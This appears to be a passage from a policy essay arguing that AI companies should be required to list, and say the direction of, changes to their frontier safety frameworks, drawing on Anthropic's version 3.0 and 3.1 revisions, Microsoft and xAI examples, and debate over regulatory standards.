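Some changes are hard to classify even in good faith. Before version 3.0, Anthropic promised a full assessment when a model had improved by a set amount, including a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the resources behind it. The new policy instead calls for risk reports every three to six months. The old rule counted as removed in the first round of coding, but the reports counted as a weaker replacement in a later round. Anthropic might call them an improvement. The old and new wordings matter more than the label, because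 readers could judge for themselves if the list gave both.

Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, even though it does not show the direction of a change. In Anthropic's redline for version 3.1, nine of the 15 blocks of edits produced the five material changes, and the other six were editorial. Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the five changes in any of its publications. Zhu acknowledges that companies could comply in form only, by marking every edit without flagging the important ones. Requiring both a list and a redline would solve much of this problem, because readers could use the list to find the changes and the redline to check that the list was complete.

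The most serious objection is that companies would promise less, because having to publish the word "weaker" beside each loosened commitment gives them a reason to avoid specific ones. Existing rules may already have had a similar effect. California and the EU both set a minimum of about one review a year, and Microsoft says it moved to that interval to match its legal obligations. xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a statement about "systemic risk acceptance criteria", a term that the EU Code defines. These examples show how legal minimums and legal language can replace more specific promises, though they do not prove that the law caused the changes.

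In return, a list would give companies some credit for the commitments they add or strengthen, many of which they now fail to mention. Preventing vague frameworks altogether would require minimum standards for their content. Gallagher favours standards written by an independent body, as in financial accounting. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites for the opposite view, says SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to settle on the best rules.

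A regulator could enforce a duty to list changes without settling that dispute, because enforcement doesn't require judging what a good safety threshold is. The regulator would still have to decide which documents the duty covers. If it covered only the framework a company designates for legal compliance, the company could keep its more detailed promises in a voluntary policy and revise them without listing the changes.
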